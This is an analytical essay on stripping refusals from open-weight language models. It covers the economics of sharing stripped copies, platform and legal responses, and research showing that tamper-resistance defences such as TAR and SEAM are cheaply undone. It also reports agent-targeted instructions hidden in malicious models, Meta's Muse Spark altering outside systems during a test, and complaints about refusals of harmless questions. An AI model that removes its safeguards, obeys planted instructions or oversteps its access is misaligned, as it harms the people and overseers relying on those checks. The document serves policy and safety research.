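The limit on paracetamol packs worked because every buyer faced it. With released weights, one person can remove the safeguards and share the modified weights with everyone else.

A simple rule shows what this changes. Suppose a person goes ahead if the value they place on a stripped model, v, is greater than the trouble of getting and using one:

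v > min(R, D) + H

R is the cost of removing the safeguards, D is the cost of finding and downloading a copy that someone else has stripped, and H is the cost of running the stripped model. All three include time and risk as well as money. A person who wants a stripped model will either remove the safeguards or download a copy, whichever costs less. Until somebody publishes a stripped copy, D is effectively infinite, so who goes ahead depends on R. Afterwards D is usually smaller than R, and making removal harder no longer affects anyone who would rather download.

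Suppose 10,000 people want a stripped version of a model that runs on an ordinary laptop, so that H is close to zero. Of these, 9,000 would accept up to $5 worth of trouble, 990 up to $100, and ten up to $1,000. If removal costs $200 and nobody shares the result, ten people end up with a stripped model. If one of the ten posts it where others can find it in a few minutes, all 10,000 get one. Raising the cost of removal to $900 changes neither number. Only a cost above $1,000 would make a difference, because it would stop all ten.

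A criminal who removed a model's safety training might prefer to keep the copy private, but people who publish such models often have other motives. Weidmann regards safety training as censorship, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and told NPR that unrestricted models must not belong only to the powerful. Some publishers want customers. A few use the models as bait, because people looking for an "uncensored" model will download files from strangers.

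Makers of copy protection for music and films faced the same problem a generation ago. Peter Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft described it in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users would always get a popular item into a copyable form, that people would copy it if they could and wanted to, and that fast connections linked them. Under these assumptions, protection that stops nearly everyone still fails, because the few who get past it can supply the rest. They advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price instead of adding more protection.

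That advice is hard to apply to AI models. A developer cannot offer a convenient legal version of an answer it means to withhold, the way a shop can sell a song more conveniently than a pirate can supply it. It could still reduce demand for stripped models by refusing fewer harmless requests. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained about refusals of harmless biology and cybersecurity questions. Some of those customers would presumably never look for a modified model if the original answered their questions.

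Biddle and colleagues also listed what a darknet needs: a way to add items, a network to carry them, storage, search, and devices that can play them. Most homes in 2002 already had a device that could play a song, but most still lack the hardware to run a very large model. One company, Hugging Face, provides almost everything else on the list for stripped models.

### Counting copies and counting users

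By Weidmann's count in May, people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 modified models. The total across all removal tools is larger. NPR found more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reported that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic.

These figures are good evidence that stripped models are easy to find, but much weaker evidence of how many people use them. One person may download several compressed versions of a model, and a program may fetch the same file each time it restarts, but a single download may also serve thousands of customers. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count includes many versions of the same model and misses those that nobody tagged.

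How common stripped models appear also depends on which models they are compared with. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a security firm called malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November. The 6,500 tagged models are about 0.2% of those, but many repositories hold image, speech or other models that never had refusals to remove. Özcan and colleagues counted over 200,000 text-generation models on the site in July 2025. The tagged models are about 3% of that total, which has surely grown since.

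None of the counts measures harm. Nobody can monitor private machines, so researchers have to rely on anecdotes. NPR reported that several accounts on X said they had used such models to make pornography, and that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on a building. The same article describes legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for police. An unknown share of the 13 million downloads must have been for purposes like these or out of curiosity.

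Downloading from strangers carries some risk, which adds to D. The malspark scan found five malicious "uncensored" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, writes that two contained a Windows trojan and the other three carried instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. An expert might inspect the file first or make a stripped copy from the official weights. A casual user is more likely to be caught, which gives them more reason to stay with the original, but only if they have heard of the danger.

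### Renting a model instead of running it

The cost of hardware separates casual from determined users only if each user has to pay it. Wright describes Abliteration, a startup founded in 2025 in Palo Alto, California, which spares its customers that cost by selling access to models whose refusals it has already removed. On 31 August 2026 it launched its latest model, a version of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released earlier that month. It was not the company's first, so people could already pay for a stripped model before then.

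In October the company added a cheaper service that runs a modified DeepSeek model. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026), also by Wright, cites tests by the news site TechCrunch in which Abliteration's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help grow a dangerous pathogen. For a customer of such a service, H is the price of a subscription or a few requests.

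The growth of this business weakens the hardware argument considerably. It also gives governments a company they can find, which they lack when people run models at home. An Abliteration spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. A legislature could require more limits, and a verifier could test the service repeatedly through the interface customers use. But the company advertises that it retains no inputs or outputs, which would make misuse difficult to trace.

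US law does not currently require such a company to add safeguards. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "alarming" that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes extending legal obligations along the supply chain, to the companies that host a model as well as the one that trained it. This would restore some of the difference between casual and determined users of the largest models. Casual users would have fewer places to buy a subscription to a stripped model, though a determined group could still rent chips and run a copy itself.

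### What platforms can do

Sites that distribute models can also make stripped copies harder to find. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The site left up another stripped GLM-5.3 by the same creator, which users could download after accepting conditions. It also left up models by other creators that were described as tools for attack. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one and left the rest.

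One difficulty is deciding what the ban covers. Removing refusals from a model doesn't show that its maker designed it for crime, and Weidmann says the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the groundwork for the technique, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about whether sites should host such models.

Scale is another difficulty. Casper and colleagues note that large platforms struggle to identify the models that break their rules. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) shows that stripped language models are only one part of the problem. A platform cannot easily test millions of repositories, and testing whether a model refuses harmful requests takes more computation than reading its label. If platforms removed only the models whose names revealed their purpose, uploaders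 would soon choose names that hid it.

Platforms can act quickly once somebody gives them a list. Hugging Face had disabled all five of the malicious models by 29 November, two days after malspark published its findings. But Cornelißen found one of the files still available that day on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash matched the malicious file's. Sites could block identical copies by sharing hashes, but this would not catch a copy that somebody had compressed again or altered slightly.

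Some people are preparing for wider removals. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available if platforms take down stripped models. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a site where members share models through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Joining requires an invitation or approval, and members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy left. On 30 November, 23 of the 33 entries in the site's public catalogue were stripped models.

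That is far fewer than the 6,500 on Hugging Face. The whole catalogue came to about 936 gigabytes, less than one compressed copy of Kimi K3 would take up. It may be small because people have little need for it yet. All the original repositories it linked to were still available without restrictions on Hugging Face on 1 December. If the large platforms removed stripped models, sites like this would probably grow, though an application process and slow downloads would put off many people who can now find the models with a simple search.

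Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker. Determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but this is different from making stripped models available to everyone.

In the earlier example, suppose that delisting raised the cost of finding a stripped copy from almost nothing to $20 worth of time and risk. The 9,000 people who would accept only $5 worth of trouble would give up, and 1,000 would remain. This assumes that removing the safeguards oneself still costs $200. If a free program can do it in ten minutes, people who can no longer find a stripped copy will make their own. A person faces only the smaller of R and D, so raising one has no effect while the other stays low.

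Delisting is therefore least useful for the small models that Heretic can strip on an ordinary computer. To have much effect on these models, platforms would also have to restrict the tool, which is available on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that could be used to develop malware because it has educational value. Delisting should work better for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because few people can strip such a model at home or run it without renting chips from a company that could refuse to host it.

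### Review and bans in the United States

A government could require platforms and hosts to do what they now do by choice. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the biggest American developers voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before public release. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the framework exempts all open models and that the government has not published what the check involves. Wright also reports that Trump and technology executives signed a document at a White House summit on 29 September saying that AI companies should "self-police", which Trump reportedly called "morally binding".

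MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues against exempting these models from the review. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark, whose version 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta kept that version on its own servers but planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should spare the new version the same scrutiny. He wants Congress to make the review permanent and mandatory, and to ban any model that fails it.

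MacCarthy considers the objection that reviewing released models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is a good reason to require safeguards, but it doesn't show that the government can learn anything from a passed review about a copy whose safeguards have been removed. To learn about such a copy, reviewers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and test what the model could then do.

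The government already has some of the necessary staff. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI released that model's weights. People had already had time to copy them, so an adverse finding could have warned users but not prevented the release. Under MacCarthy's proposal, such a test would come before release for any developer that wanted access to the US market.

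MacCarthy also disputes the common claim that no government can ban a model once its weights are public. People would still need to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban, he argues, would drive the model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as other goods on the dark web. He compares this with gun control, which he credits with greatly improving public safety even though criminals evade it.

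A commentary in Lawfare takes the opposite view, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to do more to strengthen their own and companies' cybersecurity. Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, says that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

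These writers are largely talking about different people. Lawfare and Peng are probably right that a ban would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a well-organised criminal group, but it would probably stop most businesses and many individuals, as MacCarthy argues. His argument is weakest for small models, which people can run without a cloud company, and outside US jurisdiction, where he says the US would need China's cooperation. The people most likely to obey a ban are also those least likely to do harm, and a ban takes away a model's benefits as well as its risks.

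### Laws that draw a line by cost

Some legislators have used the cost of a modification to decide when the modifier takes on legal duties. They were trying to separate large commercial projects from ordinary adaptation, a distinction similar to, but not the same as, the one between determined and casual modifiers.

European Union law gives most duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, although this threshold is indicative. If the modifier cannot find out how much computation the original used, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which for the most advanced models is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

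Removing safeguards takes far less compute than this threshold. Meta's documentation for Llama 3 states that training the version with 70 billion weights took 6.4 million GPU-hours, so a third of that is about 2.1 million. At 45 minutes on one chip each time, Volkov could have removed that model's refusals about 2.8 million times before reaching the threshold. The guidelines count operations instead of hours, but the gap is so large that the difference hardly matters.

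California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set thresholds in dollars as well as computation. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have counted a fine-tuned version of one as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That $10 million would pay for 50,000 removals at the $200 that removal cost researchers in 2023, or about 15,000 at the $650 that the former trader spent on Kimi K2.5.

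Both thresholds determine who is responsible for a model and were not meant to identify dangerous modifications. Someone who spends $10 million on further training has shaped the model enough that it makes sense to treat them as its developer. A hospital that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a model to its records has not, and would struggle to carry out a developer's safety tests. Someone who spends $9 removing a model's refusals also falls below both thresholds, although the resulting model may be far more dangerous than the hospital's.

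Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Stripping a model's safeguards often costs less than adapting it to a minority language or to legal drafting, so a limit low enough to cover that would also cover nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. Newsom made a related objection in his veto message, warning that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

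The two systems also treat modifications below their thresholds differently. Under the EU guidelines, a person who makes such a modification does not become a provider, though other laws may still apply to what they do with the model. SB 1047 would have treated a copy modified below its threshold as a derivative of the original, and would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. A developer planning to publish its weights would then have had a legal reason to find out beforehand how cheaply a stranger could remove the model's safeguards, and to make removing them harder if it could.

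## Whether training can make refusal hard to remove

A developer that wants to make refusal harder to remove has to build the protection into the weights, because users can switch off anything outside them. Several research groups have tried to train models that keep refusing after further training. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how much data, computation or skill someone who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard. If these groups succeeded, a verifier might be able to state how long a refusal test would remain a fair guide to the copies in circulation.

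### Resistance up to a budget

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". The release would then give the attacker no advantage, while other people could still use the model for its intended tasks. A defence could do this by making the model need more examples or more computation to learn the harmful task.

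They tested only the first of these, on a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. They wanted the model to stay good at identifying a person's profession but be impossible to teach to identify the person's gender. To simulate an attacker, they tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. The protected model learned to identify gender no better than a model with random weights did, and it could still identify professions.

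Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that a developer must know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it. They also expected attackers to find ways round some defences, and warned against overconfidence. Refusals are harder to protect than the case they tested, because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues gave the aim a formal definition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They measure an attack in steps. In one step, the training program processes a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights. Let h(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful fine-tuning, and let φ be the most harmfulness the developer will accept. There are two grades of resistance:

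strong resistance: h(t) ≤ φ for every t

weak resistance: h(t) ≤ φ for every t up to some limit T

Under strong resistance, no amount of fine-tuning makes the model harmful. Under weak resistance, the developer tries to make T, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to make the model harmful, larger than an attacker can afford. If each step costs c dollars, the defence stops anyone unwilling to spend cT dollars. Weak resistance is the closest thing in this research to a shelf life, although it is measured in steps instead of days.

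The definition also requires that the model keep its general ability and that the defence work against harmful data the developer has never seen. Ideally, people should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. A defence could be safe without meeting this last condition, but *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* predicts that ordinary users would then have a reason to undo it.

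### How tamper-resistant training works

The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They started with a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights and gave it an ordinary safeguard. A program then repeated this cycle:

1. It simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
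2. It measures how harmful the attacked version has become.
3. It estimates how to change the original weights so that the same attack would have done less damage.
4. It makes a small change in that direction, while keeping the model's handling of harmless text close to what it was.

The program draws on a variety of simulated attacks so that the model does not become resistant to only one. In simplified notation, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

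λ₁ × average harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × lost ability(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each aim. TAR targets the model's behaviour after tampering, whereas ordinary refusal training targets harm(θ), its behaviour as released.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to two safeguards, one of which suppressed specialised knowledge that might help with weapons. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the TAR model averaged 35.2% after tampering. Guessing would score 25%. The protection also lowered the model's score in other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

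TAR improved the other safeguard, refusal, much less. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Claimed and measured resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR's protection of specialised knowledge could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a later version of their paper, they claim only "hundreds of steps". Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in December 2024, four months after TAR.

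Qi and colleagues tested TAR and RepNoise, another defence from 2024. They used the protected models that the developers had released, and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their models could resist. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Small changes to the tests made both defences fail. In one case, Qi and colleagues only repeated the developers' own test five times and let chance vary the result.

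Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have found that even the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps if each step processes 32 examples. But TAR's original claim was in steps, so units cannot explain the gap in its case.

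*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) retested TAR and nine other defences meant to suppress specialised knowledge, using several fine-tuning settings for each. With four of the five settings, the TAR model recovered the suppressed biological knowledge after an average of 66 to 126 steps. An unprotected model reached the same score in 10 to 30 steps. With the gentlest setting, the TAR model had still not recovered the knowledge when the test ended at 510 steps. TAR therefore made the attacker's work several times longer, but an attacker who tried a few settings could still finish in far fewer than 5,000 steps.

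A newer defence called SEAM, published in May 2025, is supposed to make a model lose its general ability if anyone fine-tunes it for harm. About a year later, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks raised harmful compliance in models protected by TAR or SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

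Contrary results appeared four months after TAR and twelve months after SEAM. These intervals do not measure how long the defences would have delayed an attacker, who could have started on the first day and had no reason to publish.

### TamperBench

Defences are hard to compare when each team uses its own attacks and scores. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore put 21 models through the same tests. The models had up to about 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained with defences, including TAR.

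The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated well-meant fine-tuning on harmless data, and six were deliberate attempts to remove refusals by fine-tuning. The ninth left the weights alone and changed the model's internal calculations as it ran. For each model and kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, which made a defence less likely to pass only because the settings were poor.

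The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test in which another AI model scores replies to harmful prompts from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. The grader does not check whether dangerous instructions would work, so the score measures only willingness and apparent competence.

They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They counted a tampered model only if its exam score fell by no more than 10% of its starting value, for instance from 50% to 45%. Without this limit, the search for the highest harmfulness score sometimes produced badly damaged models. One version of Qwen3 fell from 59% on the exam to 18%.

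Even with the limit, every one of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Removing the refusals from a model of this size costs less than 50 cents by Volkov's figure, so a search of 40 attempts would cost less than $20.

TAR did best of the five defended versions, lowering the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests after tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the exam, against about 0.45 for the original. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but accepting those raised the score only to 0.24. Few people would choose a model this weak, and those who did would gain only modest protection.

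The smallest models in the benchmark also had lower harmfulness scores after tampering. They were no more likely to refuse, but their answers were worse. A developer who looked only at the overall score could therefore mistake lost ability for resistance to tampering.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences, again including TAR, to three models with 8 billion weights each. Two cut the Llama models' exam scores to below 0.10 but still left them highly harmful after tampering. Four others barely changed the average harmfulness of two of the models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

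Some defences did better against a weakened attack of at most 64 fine-tuning steps on data that was 2% harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, lowered the harmfulness score of a Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. A tuned version of TAR lowered a Llama model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, models with the same tuned defences scored at least 0.82.

The weakened attack resembles what might happen on a company's fine-tuning service, where the company can limit training and screen out most harmful data. It could also represent a business that fine-tunes a model on a large collection of text without noticing a few harmful examples in it. Someone who holds the weights and wants to remove the refusals has no reason to limit the training or the amount of harmful data.

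The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) described the 21 models as among the most popular released models, but they were much smaller than the leading ones, and some were research versions that few people use. In a few further tests, Hossain and colleagues found that models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. They did not test any model close to the size of Kimi K2.5.

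### What a step costs

The price of a training step varies, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, roughly estimates that 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion weights cost around $200, or 2 cents a step. At that price, the 5,000 steps originally claimed for TAR would cost $100, and the 66 to 126 steps that Rosati and colleagues measured would cost between $1.30 and $2.50. Casper and colleagues give a similar estimate, that thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars.

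Data could cost more than computation, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle data would be. It is probably a small obstacle to removing refusals, given that Burzyński and colleagues spent $5.

The price of computation also falls over time. The post uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about three. Together these would make a given result 4.2 times cheaper each year. Suppose removal costs C today, an attacker will spend at most B, and costs fall by a factor of r each year. If C is greater than B, the defence keeps that attacker out for

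T = ln(C / B) / ln r years

If C is less than B, the defence gives no protection at all. The table shows some results.

| Cost of removal today | Attacker's budget | Protection if costs fall 1.4 times a year | Protection if costs fall 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $100 | None | None |
| $200 | $100 | 2.1 years | 6 months |
| $10,000 | $100 | 13.7 years | 3.2 years |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 6.8 years | 1.6 years |

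The $10 row corresponds to about 500 steps, which is roughly how long the best defences have lasted in outside tests. The $200 figure comes from a project that filtered dangerous material out of the training data, a different kind of protection from refusal. No published defence of a model this size costs close to $10,000 to remove. For a defence to hold for three years against an attacker with a $10,000 budget, removing it would have to cost about $27,000 today at the slower rate of decline, or about $740,000 at the faster one.

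A larger model might take more computation to tamper with, because each step takes more. But it might need fewer steps, since larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. The post's author knew of no published measurements of how the computation needed to remove refusal grows with model size.

The protection a defence can add is also limited by the cost of training an equivalent model without the safeguard, since nobody would pay more than that to remove it. That cost is falling too. In practice the limit may be much lower, because an attacker can switch to another released model of similar ability. A developer that made offensive cyber refusals very expensive to remove would gain little while people could download GLM-5.2, which rarely refuses such requests.

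The formula makes protection look more predictable than it is, because it assumes that only prices change. The estimated cost of removing TAR's protection fell from $100 to a few dollars mainly because outsiders tested it more thoroughly, not because chips got cheaper. When someone discovers a new attack, protection that was calculated to last for years can lapse that day, even if the developer had described a slow decline.

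### A limit on slowing fine-tuning down

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues published a mathematical argument that one broad approach to defence, making fine-tuning slower, cannot keep out a capable attacker, however much a developer strengthens it.

Fine-tuning lowers a model's error on new examples by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The safe size of each move depends on how sharply the error curves as the weights change. If it curves sharply, a long move overshoots and makes the error worse, so the program has to make many short moves. For the simplest form of training, the number of steps needed in the worst case is about

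k = (L × d / ε)²

Here L is the greatest curvature, d is the distance from the starting weights to suitable new ones, and ε is how precisely the program must reach them. Doubling L quadruples the number of steps. More advanced training methods depend less on L but still slow down as it rises.

A developer cannot easily increase the distance d, because a trained model is usually already close to weights that suit a new task. Rosati and colleagues therefore built a defence, SpecDef, that raises the curvature while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. When the defence was strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the protected models, although their exam scores before fine-tuning had barely changed.

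SpecDef has a serious drawback, which is that it blocks harmless fine-tuning as well, and with it much of the benefit of releasing weights.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo it by making the model larger. Let M be the greatest factor by which any layer of the model can stretch its input. The defence works by making M very large. An attacker who makes the model about k times as large can reduce this factor to

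M^(1/k)

If M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the factor to a thousand, and tripling it, to a hundred. The developer can keep raising M, but the model size and training time the attacker needs rise much more slowly. In an experiment on a small model, making the defence 100 times stronger raised the size the attacker needed from about 4 times that of the protected model to about 10 times. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The paper that introduced SpecDef therefore also showed how to break it.

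The proof relies on technical assumptions about how models are built, and it covers only defences that work by slowing training. It does not rule out other approaches, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or tying the weights to particular hardware. The attack also takes expertise that most people lack, though one expert could automate it, as Weidmann did for simpler methods with Heretic.

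Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. They think slowing fine-tuning can help with safety, for example by making it harder to remove refusals by accident. For security, they say it would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

TamperBench offers some support for the more modest aim. After well-meant fine-tuning on harmless data, the undefended Llama 3 model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35. A version with a defence called CRL scored 0.26 and kept nearly all its ability on the exam. Under deliberate attack, both versions averaged 0.85.

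### Could a developer state a shelf life?

Qi and colleagues compare tamper resistance with the ratings of household safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover other tools or longer attacks. A developer could likewise state that its model's refusals withstand a given number of steps of a given kind of fine-tuning, and outsiders could check the claim.

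But a safe that resists a burglar for 15 minutes is useful mainly because an alarm may bring someone before the burglar finishes. Nobody will interrupt a person fine-tuning a model at home, and once one person has removed the refusals, everyone can use that copy.

No defence published so far justifies stating how long refusals will last against people who want to remove them. For models with up to about 8 billion weights, overcoming the best independently measured resistance costs an attacker a few dollars, and the defence that did best in TamperBench's tests of refusal cut the model's exam score by more than half. For the largest models, there is too little evidence to state any period.

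A developer could make a narrower promise to people who want to keep the safeguards. It might test a model by fine-tuning it on harmless medical text and report that, after 1,000 steps, the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. A hospital planning 500 steps on similar text could reasonably rely on that result, and would know to test the model again if it trained it for more than 1,000 steps.

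## Which verified properties survive release

Most of the evidence about removing safeguards concerns refusals. The custody argument does too, and its first premise is that the verified property is a behaviour stored in the weights. But a verifier can also check properties that fine-tuning a copy does not change, and release affects these findings differently.

### Four properties compared

Suppose a verifier establishes four facts about a model before its release. A particular file contains the weights the verifier tested. The developer left certain documents out of the training data. The model refuses dangerous requests. Even experts who fine-tune the model cannot get it to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The last fact describes the model's capability ceiling, the most it can do after someone has tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities.

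| Verified property | What ends or weakens the finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of a file | Neither release nor time | A matching hash means the same file, whoever holds it |
| How the model was trained | Neither release nor time | Later training by other people cannot change what the developer did |
| Whether the model refuses | Release ends it | Anyone with a copy can remove the refusals or download a copy without them |
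| Capability ceiling | Time wears it down | The testers have already removed the safeguards, but methods of drawing out ability keep improving |

The table's entry for refusal is about misuse by strangers after a popular public release. A hospital with an unaltered copy can still rely on the refusal test.

A finding about training stays true of the original weights but may not describe a modified copy. For example, if a developer left documents on dangerous viruses out of the training data, someone else can train a copy on them. An investigator who finds a suspicious model might want to know which original it came from. The UK AI Security Institute compares methods for tracing this to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because people can evade them with some effort but they are still useful. Even when the original is known, its training record does not show what a model can do, though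 for questions of misuse the record is mainly useful as evidence about the upper limit of what the model can do.

### Testing a model after removing its safeguards

Testers estimate a capability ceiling by modifying the model as an attacker would. They remove its refusals, train it further in the dangerous field, give it useful tools, and then measure its ability. Tse and colleagues also suggest changes such as editing the weights directly, altering the model's internal calculations as it runs, and merging it with another model. Testers need full access to the weights for this. Tse and colleagues call such testing a necessary step before an open release, and the UK AI Security Institute calls it a crucial one.

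A ceiling also depends on who is trying to reach it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's. If a professional team publishes what it makes, ordinary users can download it. Testers therefore have to imitate the most capable group likely to try, even if nearly everyone who downloads the model is an amateur.

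A single person can publish a copy of a model with its refusals removed, and the results of a refusal test won't apply to that copy. A measurement of the most the model can do will still cover it, provided the testers tried at least as hard as the person who made the copy.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's staff ran a test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical experts, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computation, but who cannot afford to train an equivalent model from scratch.

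OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions to practise on. In some of this practice, gpt-oss had to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had deliberately added to laboratory protocols.

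One of the biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. Human experts score about 20%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher. A verifier who tested only refusals would have given the original model a perfect mark without measuring this ability. The fine-tuned model remained below the expert standard, however, at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

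OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had already rated o3 below this level, so Wallace and colleagues used o3 for comparison. On their own four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below "High" therefore depends partly on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

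In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 exercises that involve breaking into software to find a hidden string of text. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. They also tested whether it could carry out an attack from start to finish on five simulated computer networks. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of these attacks without hints.

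Removing refusals could not have helped here, because the original model refused none of the cyber tests. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches.

### Comparison with models already public

OpenAI says it also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what public models could do in biology. This question is about added risk, since another model gives people little new if they can already download an equally capable one.

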